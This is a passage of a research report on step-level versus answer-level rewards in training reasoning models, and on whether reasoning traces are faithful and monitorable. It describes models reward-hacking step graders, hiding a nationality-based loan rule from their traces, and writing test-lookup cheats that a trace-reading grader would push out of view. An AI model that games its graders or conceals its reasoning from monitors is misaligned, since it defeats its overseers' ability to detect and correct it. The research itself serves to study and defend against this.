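| SFT, then answer filtering | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| SFT, then ORM as reward | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then PRM as reward | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first four rows, the two kinds of supervision gave similar final-answer error, but the models trained on human traces made far fewer reasoning errors. Outcome supervision needed much less labelling, one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for a full trace.

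In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. A model trained by answer filtering correctly calculated that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its trace included the nonsensical phrase "goes out 6 face masks every day".

The size of the gap in trace error is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if a step counted as faulty only when both annotators said so, and rise to 31.7% if one annotator was enough. Under the same two rules, the 11.4% would fall to 4.8% or rise to 18.0%.

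Adding answer filtering after SFT lowered final-answer error under majority voting from 22.3% to 20.2%, while trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%. The rise in trace error is not statistically significant, but it is in the same direction as the loss of validity that GRPO caused in some of the maze experiments.

The paper's abstract reports that final-answer error fell from 16.8% to 12.7% and trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%. It would be easy to read these as the effect of replacing outcome supervision with process supervision, but they compare the team's best system with earlier systems from other groups:

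| Figure | System |
|---|---|
| 16.8% final-answer error | Codex, 175 billion parameters, prompted with examples, with an ORM choosing the solution |
| 14.0% trace error | PaLM, 540 billion parameters, prompted with examples |
| 12.7% and 3.4% | The team's 70-billion-parameter model, after SFT on human traces and reinforcement learning against an ORM, with an ORM choosing the solution |

The decreases therefore combine the effects of a different base model, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and selection. The best system's reward model also learned only from outcome labels.

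An outcome-supervised reward model behaved much like a process-supervised one. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

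The scores most relevant to the effect of training alone are those where the model wrote a single solution, without a reward model choosing among several. Final-answer error was 41.1% after SFT, 35.0% after adding answer filtering, 34.4% after adding the PRM as a reward, and 31.2% after adding the ORM. Rewarding steps with a PRM was barely better than answer filtering. However, the PRM was trained on relatively few human labels, so a better one might have helped more.

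### Step labels win at selection

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison using GPT-4, a more capable base model, with harder problems and far more labels. Their PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. It beat both an ORM and majority voting at every number of solutions per problem they tried, up to more than a thousand, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

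The large PRM and ORM had been trained on different sets of solutions, so the gap between them might not have been due to the labels. The team therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels did better at every size of training set.

The same experiment helps explain why. When the large PRM labelled each whole solution as correct or incorrect, those labels trained a better selector than labels based only on the final answer. Checking only the final answer marks a solution correct even if its reasoning is faulty, so the reward model learns from wrong labels. Step labels did better still, probably because they also identify the first mistake in a wrong solution.

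This is strong evidence that step labels produce better selectors, but it doesn't show that rewarding steps trains a model to give better answers. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned the model that wrote the solutions once, to put each step on its own line, and did not train it with reinforcement learning. They call that training a natural next step and say they deliberately left it out. The 78.2% measures how well the PRM selects from a fixed set of solutions.

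### Why DeepSeek left PRMs out

DeepSeek's developers tried training with process reward models (PRMs), but *DeepSeek-R1* lists this among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Finally, the team considers reward hacking, where a model exploits a grader's errors, inevitable with a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM takes more computing power and complicates training.

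The team agrees that process reward models (PRMs) are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but says their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small relative to the extra computation. It adds that its own failure with PRMs does not show that they can't produce effective reasoning models.

The paper gives no accuracy figures for a run with a PRM, so this is an informed judgement about drawbacks, not a measured comparison. Another part of R1's training gives some support to the concern about hacking. In the last round of reinforcement learning, the developers used learned models of human preference to reward general tasks. They did so only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Those models did not score reasoning steps, but a PRM is open to the same kind of exploitation.

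### How a model can earn step reward without solving the problem

The apple problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is

0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × (1 if the solution is correct, otherwise 0)

A model writes "23 − 20 = 3; 3 + 6 = 8" and answers 8. One of its two steps is correct, so it earns 0.20. Another output first restates the problem:

> There are 23 apples. The cafeteria uses 20. It then buys 6. 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 8. The answer is 8.

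Four of these five steps are correct, so the output earns 0.32 for the same wrong answer.

GRPO magnifies this small difference. If three outputs in a group each receive a reward of 0.20 and the padded one receives 0.32, the average is 0.23 and the standard deviation is about 0.052. The padded output then gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If only answers were rewarded, a single correct output in a group of four would get the same +1.73. So when every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO can reinforce padding as strongly as it would reinforce a right answer.

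Rahman and colleagues tested this reward, with a learned PRM as the grader, and found that the model broke simple operations into many small steps. Its reward rose steadily during training, but it had the lowest test accuracy of the four reward designs they compared. Two other designs failed in different ways:

- One design divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The model learned to put the whole solution into a single step, so that one approval earned the full amount.
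- Before the team set strict rules on format, the model added an unrelated problem that it had already solved to the end of its output. The PRM graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure in a run that added rewards for good behaviour to the reward for a correct answer. By step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy was falling. The book argues that changing the reward weights would only change where the problem appeared, because the model could still earn each reward separately.

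### Making one reward depend on the other

The remedy in *What Broke & Why* is a gate that gives the other rewards only when the answer is correct. All four wrong outputs in the apple example then get zero, so padding them does not increase their reward.

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, tested gates on mathematics problems with three linked parts. During training, the model could see solutions to the first two parts as hints for the third. A language model judged whether each solution was correct and rated its reasoning from 1 to 5. A wrong solution earned nothing, and a correct one with rating p earned

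0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p ÷ 4)

A correct solution rated 2 therefore earned 0.8, and one rated 4 or more earned 1.

| Reward for reasoning in wrong solutions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (full gate) | 45.65% |
| Reduced (partial gate) | 41.30% |
| Full (no gate) | 39.13% |

Without a gate, 34.2% of incorrect solutions had reasoning rated 3 or higher. The last part of each problem usually asks for a proof, so a model can copy the statement it must prove and put plausible but invalid steps before it.

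The accuracy figures are weak evidence for the gate. Of the data set's 151 problems, 105 were for training and 46 for testing, and the difference between the full gate and no gate is three test problems. The comparison also lacks a version that rewards only the answer, so it doesn't show whether rating the reasoning helped.

*OpenReward* (2025) provides some evidence on that point from a different task, training a model to judge long outputs from AI agents. The model can use tools such as search to gather evidence, and it is rewarded for using them only when its final judgement is correct. It searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of whether the judgement was correct, and too little when the reward depended on the final judgement alone.

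Giving step rewards only when the final answer is correct removes all feedback from any group of attempts without a correct answer. On very hard problems, where step rewards could help most, the model again learns nothing from an attempt that was right until its last line.

The opposite gate rewards a correct answer only if every step passes a check. In the apple problem, the output whose two errors cancel would get no reward. This gate directly discourages right answers with faulty traces, but it depends heavily on an accurate checker. If a PRM wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, a valid solution with 12 steps has a 46% chance of losing its reward.

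Rahman and colleagues also tried a compromise they call selective advantage. Training uses the advantage of the whole solution but skips the update for any step whose own verdict disagrees with it. In the earlier GRPO example, training would no longer make the correct "23 − 20 = 3" less probable because its output ended in a wrong answer, or make "23 − 20 = 4" more probable because its output ended in a right one. This was the most accurate of their four designs, averaging 44.0% on three mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% when only the PRM's overall verdict counted. It still needed extra penalties to stop the model from writing more and more steps.

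### Exact checks on synthetic problems

A program that checks every step exactly removes one source of reward hacking, the errors of a learned grader. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used synthetic word problems that allow such checking in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 operations, ran GRPO on problems with 11 to 14, and tested the models on problems with up to 20.

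For each quantity in the reference solution, the checker tested whether the model's trace gave it the same value and calculated it from the same quantities. The step reward was based on these checks. Padding the trace with extra steps didn't increase the reward, because the checker looked only for quantities in the reference solution. The researchers tried several mixtures of step and answer reward, as well as the strict gate, which rewards the answer only if every step is correct.

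Adding step checks to the reward raised single-attempt scores by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues report that a mixture with 80% of the weight on steps gave the best balance. The strict gate also brought substantial gains. The models made fewer structural errors, such as leaving out a quantity or using the wrong inputs.

A solution counts as correct only if its answer and all its steps are right, so the score can rise even when answers become no more accurate. Suppose a model answers 40% of problems correctly both before and after a change in the reward, but the share of those solutions with all steps right rises from 75% to 87.5%. Its score would rise from 30% to 35%. The experiment shows that step checks produced more fully correct solutions, but not how much of the gain came from more accurate answers.

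### Partial credit for a small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, measured answer accuracy separately. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K using GRPO with different mixtures of the two rewards. The process reward was the share of steps whose result matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. For some of the models, they assessed the validity of traces on 45 questions.

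| Reward | Correct answers | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 56% |
| Answer only | 53.75% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% answer | 49.30% | not reported |
| 50% process, 50% answer | 57.40% | not reported |
| 90% process, 10% answer | 61.10% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% |

The model rewarded only for its steps was 10 points more accurate in its answers than the model rewarded only for its answers. However, its reasoning traces were the least valid of those assessed, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that process rewards improved validity. The traces were also much longer than the reference solutions, which gave them more room for contradictions. Even the share of steps that matched the reference, which the reward is based on, was lower than for the answer-only model (64% compared with 77%).

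The accuracy gain may come from partial credit. GRPO compared five outputs per problem. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, all five outputs will be wrong in 59% of groups, and a reward for the answer alone then gives no signal. A reward for calculations that match the reference solution can still score an output with some matching calculations above one with none. In GSM8K, the last calculation in the reference solution usually gives the final answer, so this "process-only" reward also depends partly on the answer.

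The 90% mixture is the strongest evidence here for step rewards, since it improved both accuracy and validity over the answer-only model. But Palandye and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, and 45 questions is a very small sample, so the low score for the 10% mixture, which they attribute to conflicting signals, could be due to chance.

### Rewards from a step-checking model

Rahman and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a process reward model (PRM) as the reward. Their best PRM explains its view of each step before judging it, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.4% accuracy on six mathematics tests when rewarded by this verdict, and 43.9% when rewarded by a check of its final answer. The PRM had no access to correct answers, which makes the result notable for problems without known answers.

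This result is weaker evidence for rewarding individual steps. The reward was a single verdict, and every token in a solution received the same advantage, just as with a check of the final answer. A PRM that judged steps without explaining them reached 44.1%, level with answer checking, so the written explanations seem to have mattered more than dividing the solution into steps. On two of the six tests, which have only 30 problems each, the lead was a single problem.

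### A positive result with step values

*Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards steps for their value instead of their correctness. Its method, AttnRL, has a model write several solutions, then continue again from selected steps. A step's value is the share of its continuations that reach the right answer. The step's advantage depends on how far that value exceeds the values at the start of the problem and at the previous branching point.

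Suppose a model solves the apple problem from the start half the time, succeeds in 80% of continuations after "23 − 20 = 3", and succeeds in 20% after "23 − 20 = 4". The correct subtraction gets a positive advantage and the incorrect one gets a negative advantage, even if a solution containing the error ends in the correct answer, 9. This method uses no learned PRM, so the model has no step grader to exploit. Repeating a fact from the question gets little reward because it hardly changes the chance of success.

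The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. TreeRL is an earlier method that computes step values in the same way.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 49.7% | 66.0% |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 55.0% | 66.3% |
| TreeRL | 55.1% | 66.9% |
| AttnRL | 57.2% | 68.7% |

AttnRL beat GRPO by 2.2 and 2.4 points, while TreeRL beat GRPO by only 0.1 and 0.6, so step values alone seem to have contributed little. AttnRL also branches at steps that later parts of the solution draw on heavily, spends more attempts on hard problems, and discards outputs that would not affect training. These changes may account for most of its lead over GRPO.

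The method also doesn't check whether any step is valid. A mistake can keep a high value if the model often recovers from it. AttnRL is process supervision in that each step gets its own feedback, but all of that feedback comes from final answers.

### What made a step reward useful

Step rewards improved accuracy most clearly when the step scores were closely tied to reaching the right answer. AttnRL estimates that connection directly, and the reference calculations in GSM8K include the answer itself. The statistical guarantees for process supervision similarly assume that the step rewards add up to the outcome. Step rewards can also help more when a model rarely solves its training problems.

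Step feedback improved the validity of reasoning mainly when models could already reach the right answer through faulty steps, as in Uesato and colleagues' comparison of training on human traces with filtering by final answer. Even there, the advantage depended on the starting point. Once the model had learned from human traces and an outcome reward model chose its solutions, answer filtering led to a trace error of 3.7%, essentially the same as the 3.8% with a process reward model as both reward and selector.

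Step rewards did harm when the model could earn them without solving the problem, especially when the score depended on how the model divided its text into steps. Giving step rewards only when the answer is correct, or scoring steps against a fixed list of required results, prevents the simplest forms of padding. Neither method makes a learned PRM accurate, and none of these experiments tested whether the final answer depended on the rewarded steps.

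## Training models so that the trace matters

Developers who want to learn from a model's traces can train it to mention what led to its answer, or train it to rely on the steps it writes. Training for one doesn't guarantee the other, since a model can rely on steps that leave out the reason for its answer, or state the reason in steps that don't affect the answer.

### A trace that drives the answer and hides the reason

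*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study from 2025, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model to approve or reject loan applications. Each application listed the person's age, gender, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. In the main experiment, the correct decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American, regardless of the other details. GRPO rewarded correct decisions, with smaller rewards for layout and for giving a valid answer. The rest of the trace did not affect the reward.

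The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Its traces never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of outputs, compared with 42.8% before training, usually in a summary of the application. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, both applicants spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model described this as a minor concern in the Canadian's trace and as a sign of high risk in the American's.

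The researchers then took 1,200 outputs whose traces did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the trace and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so most decisions depended on the trace, even though it left out the reason. Some of this may be because the traces end with sentences that nearly state the decision, as in Zaman and Srivastava's swaps.

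Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already writes. If none of its traces openly uses nationality, none can earn a higher reward for doing so. The study found some support for this with other attributes, such as age and occupation. When openly using an attribute correlated with correct decisions before training, the model tended to do it more often afterwards, though the changes were small. Earlier training may also be part of the reason the model doesn't mention nationality, since developers train chat models to avoid discriminatory reasoning.

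### When answer rewards make traces more informative

Rewarding correct answers can also make traces more open, although Anthropic's team found that such gains soon level off. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested when the gains appear. They trained two models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics, code, science, instruction following (tasks whose output must meet stated constraints), or mixtures of these. They rewarded only accuracy and format.

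Another model read each trace and judged whether a planted hint had influenced the answer. The monitorability score is the share of influenced answers it caught, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it cleared. Catching 80% and clearing 90% gives 0.72, while flagging every trace gives zero. The table shows the average gains for the two models on science, code and general questions.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
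|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures use the best checkpoint in each run, so chance variation inflates them and makes the later gains look smaller. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Varied data kept improving the traces for longest, and instruction-following data helped even when it came last. Adding 600 steps of it after training on the other three kinds gave Qwen3-4B a peak score of 0.639, compared with 0.542 without it. The smaller model scored 0.566 with it and 0.420 without it.

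More informative traces did not reliably accompany better answers. Task performance rose in most runs, but training on instruction following alone substantially lowered the smaller model's performance while making its traces easier to monitor. In another comparison, raising the output limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved performance but lowered monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29.

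Harder training problems did not help either. The smaller model scored 0.39 for monitorability after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. This is evidence against the idea, which Anthropic's team had also tested, that harder problems make traces more revealing. However, the model trained on hard problems also performed much worse, probably because it rarely found a right answer to reinforce, so its lower monitorability score partly reflects how little it learned.

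It is unclear whether the models came to rely more on their traces. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the gains did not come from greater reliance on the trace. In checkpoints with more informative traces, the answer tokens tended to give more attention weight to the question and less to the trace, but attention weights don't show what caused an answer. In a more direct test, the team changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that did better on this test also tended to have more informative traces, while the results for the smaller model were mixed.

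### How answer rewards change reliance on the trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured reliance throughout training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with answer rewards on 40 tasks, including algorithmic puzzles and mathematics, and used two measures:

- **Causal importance.** The researchers cut the trace off after each token and recorded the probability that the model then gave to its final answer. The score is the average difference between these probabilities and the probability after the full trace, using a standard measure of distance. If the model is already sure of its answer after the first few words, the score is close to zero.
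- **Sufficiency.** A program deleted the answer from the trace, and GPT-4o-mini tried to work it out, once with the question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer directly gave similar or better accuracy, so the traces probably contributed little. This fits the earlier calculation that outcome rewards improve traces only to the extent that better traces lead to better answers.

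*Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports a more favourable result for a model of the same family and size. GRPO on mathematics raised the model's accuracy from 0.59 to 0.62 and strengthened the causal link between its reasoning and its answers. The choice of task may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues also found that the trace's causal importance rose on geometry problems, where the model wrote out slopes, line equations and intersections. But on a matrix-manipulation task, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans.

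### Rewarding reliance, or hiding the question

Yu and colleagues found two ways to prevent the decline. One was to fine-tune on a small set of good traces before reinforcement learning. The other was to add causal importance and sufficiency to the reward. This second method improved both measures and matched the accuracy of training on answer rewards alone.

Using the two measures together prevents a model from scoring well by writing filler. A model could raise causal importance by writing filler and stating its answer only in the last line, because cutting the trace anywhere before that line would change the answer. That trace would fail the sufficiency test, which deletes the answer and requires the remaining text to lead to it.

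Mendi and Bent tried a reward for dependence in their task of deciding when an assistant should speak. The reward did not measurably improve faithfulness, or even dependence, compared with the untrained model or a model rewarded only for accuracy. They suggest that the model could earn the reward by needing some text where the reasoning normally goes, whatever that text contained. Results differed more between three random seeds of the accuracy-only training than between rewards, so comparing single runs could easily have shown a false improvement.

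*Drop the Act* (2026) instead targets reasoning that a model writes after it has settled on an answer. A probe detects this from the model's internal states, and training uses the probe to filter rewards without updating it. Such reasoning fell by 11% to 100% across four domains. Removing it makes the trace less misleading but does not in itself make the answer depend more on the remaining steps.

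*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) takes a stricter approach, in which a model reads the question and writes a trace, then predicts the answer from the trace alone. Training rewarded the model according to how much more probable its trace made the correct answer than a trace from the untrained model did. For the apple problem, "3 + 6" would be enough to get 9, but "add the remaining apples to the new ones" would not.

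The table compares this method with similar training in which the model could still see the question. This method scored 3.6 points lower on average, but the gap varied widely.

| Test | Before training | Question visible | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Arithmetic | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
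| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

The 13-point loss on MMLU may arise because a short trace must include everything relevant from the question and its answer options. On arithmetic, a trace can include only the few numbers that matter.

Hiding the question guarantees that the answer depends on the trace, but not that the trace gives the real reason. If the model can answer a question immediately, it could choose the answer first and then write a trace that contains it. Viteri and colleagues aim for traces that are informative enough to produce the answer, not for complete faithfulness. They found that traces from Llama also helped other models, including the much older GPT-2, predict the answers. This is their best evidence that the traces contain ordinary, readable reasoning, because a private code would be unlikely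 to work for all of those models.

### Changing the gradient instead of the reward

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) let the model see the question and kept the ordinary reward for correct answers. They changed only how training updates the weights. They wanted information to reach the answer through the trace instead of directly from the question.

In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model solved multiplication and division problems. Each problem came with a hint that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain number, and the guess was right 75% of the time. A model could therefore score 75% by copying the guess without doing any arithmetic.

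A small example shows why reinforcement learning favours copying. Suppose the model calculates correctly half the time. In each group of four outputs, two copy the hint and two calculate, one correctly and one incorrectly. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Hint | Each copied answer | Correct calculation | Incorrect calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (75% of problems) | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
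| Wrong (25% of problems) | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Across all problems, the average advantage is +0.29 for copying and −0.29 for calculating. As in Anthropic's outcome training, mentioning the hint does not change the reward.

Jia and colleagues tested four changes to the update. None of them changed how the model generated outputs or how those outputs were rewarded.

- **Update mask.** A transformer uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens. When training recalculates the probability of the answer, this method blocks attention from the answer tokens to the question. The update can then improve the answer only by using the trace. The drawback is that the model could see the question when it wrote the answer, so the update works with different probabilities from the ones that produced the output.
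- **Gradient mask.** The answer tokens can still use the question, which keeps the probabilities the same, but no gradient passes back through those attention links. Training therefore doesn't directly reinforce reading the answer off the question.
- **CoT Gradient.** The calculation again stays the same, but the weights learn only from the work they do at trace positions. The loss on the answer still counts, because its gradient can flow back into the internal states of the trace. This differs from masking the answer's loss, which would remove that signal altogether.
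- **FACT.** This method makes small changes to the model's internal representation of the question, chosen to disrupt the prediction as much as possible, and then trains the model under that disturbance. This makes the direct route from the question less reliable.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints increasingly often, but its traces seldom mentioned them. With all four alternative methods, the traces mentioned hints substantially more often. Overall accuracy settled near 75% for ordinary training and most of the alternatives, which is what a model would get by simply following the hint. CoT Gradient was clearly more accurate than the other methods on problems with wrong hints, so it seems to have reduced the model's reliance on hints as well as making that reliance more visible.

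The mention rate is an imperfect measure because it counts any trace that contains the hinted number. When the hint is right, a trace that calculates the answer correctly will contain that number even if the model ignored the hint. In a more convincing second test, the team changed the hinted number either in the question or in the trace and measured which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, changing the question increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, changing the trace had an effect that was about as large or larger. The results for FACT were less consistent.

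### Making cheating visible without stopping it

In the second experiment, Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters repaired faulty programs. The prompt included some of the tests that the repaired program had to pass, and the reward depended only on those tests. A model could cheat by writing a lookup table that returned the expected output for each test input. In one example, the prompt told the model not to do this.

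Under every training method, the 4-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and lookup tables became common. After ordinary training or gradient masking, the traces almost never contained the table. In one trace from ordinary training, the model repeated vague concerns about unusual inputs, then gave a table as its answer. With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, the model much more often drafted the table in its trace before answering. A person reading those traces could catch the cheating, but the programs were no better. The larger model showed the same pattern.

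The third experiment tested whether this openness carries over to hints absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics without hints, using either ordinary training or CoT Gradient, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. On problems without hints, the two resulting models were equally accurate, and they followed wrong hints about equally often. When the ordinary model followed a hint, its traces mentioned the hint less often as training went on. When the CoT Gradient model followed one, about 90% of its traces contained the hinted number by the end of training.

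The two masking methods required too much computation for this experiment because they don't work with the fast attention software that large models use. CoT Gradient works with that software, although it adds some computation. Nobody has yet shown that CoT Gradient is effective for the largest models or for long tasks with subtler shortcuts.

The researchers also wanted a measure of faithfulness that needs no planted hint. They tested several candidates on two models, which acknowledged hints in 89.4% and 54.3% of the cases where a hint had changed their answer. One candidate, how much the answer changes when the trace is removed, ranked the two models in the wrong order. Angdembay and colleagues had similarly found, in their comparison with human judgements, that strong dependence on the trace was a sign of unfaithfulness. The researchers therefore relied mainly on how sensitive the answer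 was to small changes in the internal representations of the trace and the question. This measure ranked the models correctly, but with only two models, there was a 50% chance of getting the order right by guessing.

### Telling models to report hints

Instructing a model to report outside influences takes less effort than training it to do so. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tried this with 11 models on multiple-choice questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. With ordinary instructions to think step by step, 20.7% of outputs mentioned the hint. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference (21.8%). When the prompt told them to check for hints and report any they found, every output in the main experiment counted as acknowledging the hint.

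In a separate comparison of 660 outputs, accuracy fell from 43.6% with the ordinary prompt to 27.7% with the instruction to report hints, while the share of answers that followed the wrong hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. The instruction may have made the hint more influential by drawing attention to it. But the questions were not matched between the two conditions, so some of the difference may come from their difficulty.

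When there was no hint, 68.2% of outputs (150 of 220) still counted as reporting one. This probably overstates the number of false reports. Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint", "notice" and "metadata", so an output that correctly said there was no hint could count as a false report. The same weakness affects the perfect score in the main experiment, but not the fall in accuracy, which depends only on the answers.

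### Training traces to predict what the model would do

A useful trace has to distinguish hints that changed the answer from hints that did not. Hase and Potts (2026) train models to do this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* by testing whether a trace helps a reader predict the model's answer to an altered version of the question.

One question in their study describes a woman who ate the last donut, which her husband had been saving, and asks whether this was morally unacceptable. The user adds that they think the answer is no. The training method works as follows:

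1. The model answers the question with the user's opinion and again without it. In this case, it answers no with the opinion and yes without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, sees the version with the opinion, along with the trace and answer. It predicts what the first model would answer if the opinion were absent.
3. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful. A trace that discusses only donuts and manners would probably lead the simulator to predict no, which is wrong.
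4. An untrained copy of the model rewrites traces that fail, stating the influence directly. It makes up to ten attempts to produce a trace from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the faithful traces more probable and the unfaithful ones less probable.

After training, the model argued in its trace for the donut question that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view. It still answered no. Training had changed what the trace disclosed, but the model deferred to the user as much as before. Hase and Potts intended this, because their method does not specify which evidence a model should use.

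They measured success with the square root of the monitorability score that Xiong and colleagues used. For the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, this measure rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the traces. The improvement also extended to kinds of hint the model had not seen in training.

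Rewriting the traces worked better than reinforcement learning alone. It reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On new kinds of hint, rewriting scored 81%, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, whereas rewriting shortened it slightly to 133, so greater openness did not require longer traces.

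Accuracy usually changed by one or two points, mostly downwards. In one check on science and engineering questions that benefit from reasoning, accuracy was 90.2% before training and 90.1% after. Hase and Potts did not reward correct answers during this training, and they expect that rewarding them would remove the small loss.

The method worked much less well when the model writing the trace could not anticipate how the question would change. A trace can mention a hint in the prompt, but it can't cover every change someone might make to the question. In a second set of experiments, where a language model altered the questions more freely, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from changes in the model's answers rather than its traces, and on MMLU there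 was no gain.

Training also helped less with hints against an option. When a note marked an option as incorrect, Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57%, whereas it rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. The model learned to handle the training examples with notes against an option perfectly, but this did not carry over to new questions.

Rewarding a model for disclosing a behaviour can also encourage the behaviour. The method gives extra weight to traces that correct a wrong guess by a simulator that sees only the answer. The simulator usually guesses wrong only when the hint has changed the model's answer, so the extra weight favours following the hint as well as admitting it. Hase and Potts set the weight at 5 because this kept the influence of hints roughly constant in large models. They found that a higher weight could make the models follow hints more often.

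## What AI developers report about grading reasoning in training

To train models to disclose hints, Hase and Potts needed a grader that read the traces. OpenAI and Anthropic try to keep graders from reading their main models' traces during reinforcement learning, so that the traces stay useful for spotting misbehaviour. In 2026, both companies disclosed that they had accidentally exposed some of those traces to graders. The affected models are far more capable than any in the controlled experiments, but the companies were training products, and for most of these models they have no matching version trained without the exposure to use as a comparison.

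### The case for leaving traces ungraded

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect ungraded traces to be informative. Reinforcement learning favours traces that help the model reach a rewarded answer, so a trace should contain reasoning that the answer depends on. And if nothing in the trace can lower the reward, training gives the model no incentive to leave anything out. In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitors given the trace did substantially better than monitors given only the model's actions and answers.

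A grader that reads the trace can create an incentive to leave things out. Suppose a model writes four programs for a coding task, and two of them cheat by looking up the expected test results. One grader sees only the programs and gives 1 to each program that passes the tests. Another also sees the traces and gives 0 if a trace describes cheating. GRPO would turn these rewards into the following advantages:

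| Output | Grader sees the program | Grader also sees the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Honest program that passes | +0.58 | +1 |
| Honest program that fails | −1.73 | −1 |
| Cheating program, trace describes the cheating | +0.58 | −1 |
| Cheating program, trace leaves it out | +0.58 | +1 |

A grader that sees the reasoning trace discourages open cheating, but it reinforces hidden cheating as strongly as honest success. Earlier research found that this pressure can remove signs of cheating from a trace while the cheating continues. OpenAI's researchers therefore recommended against strong optimisation pressure on the traces of leading models, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

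This can happen by accident. A grader that favours confident writing may give an output a higher score because its reasoning sounds confident, even if the grader's instructions cover only the answer. Rewarding correct mathematical steps carries less of this risk when a program checks them, because the model's wording doesn't change whether a sum is correct.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

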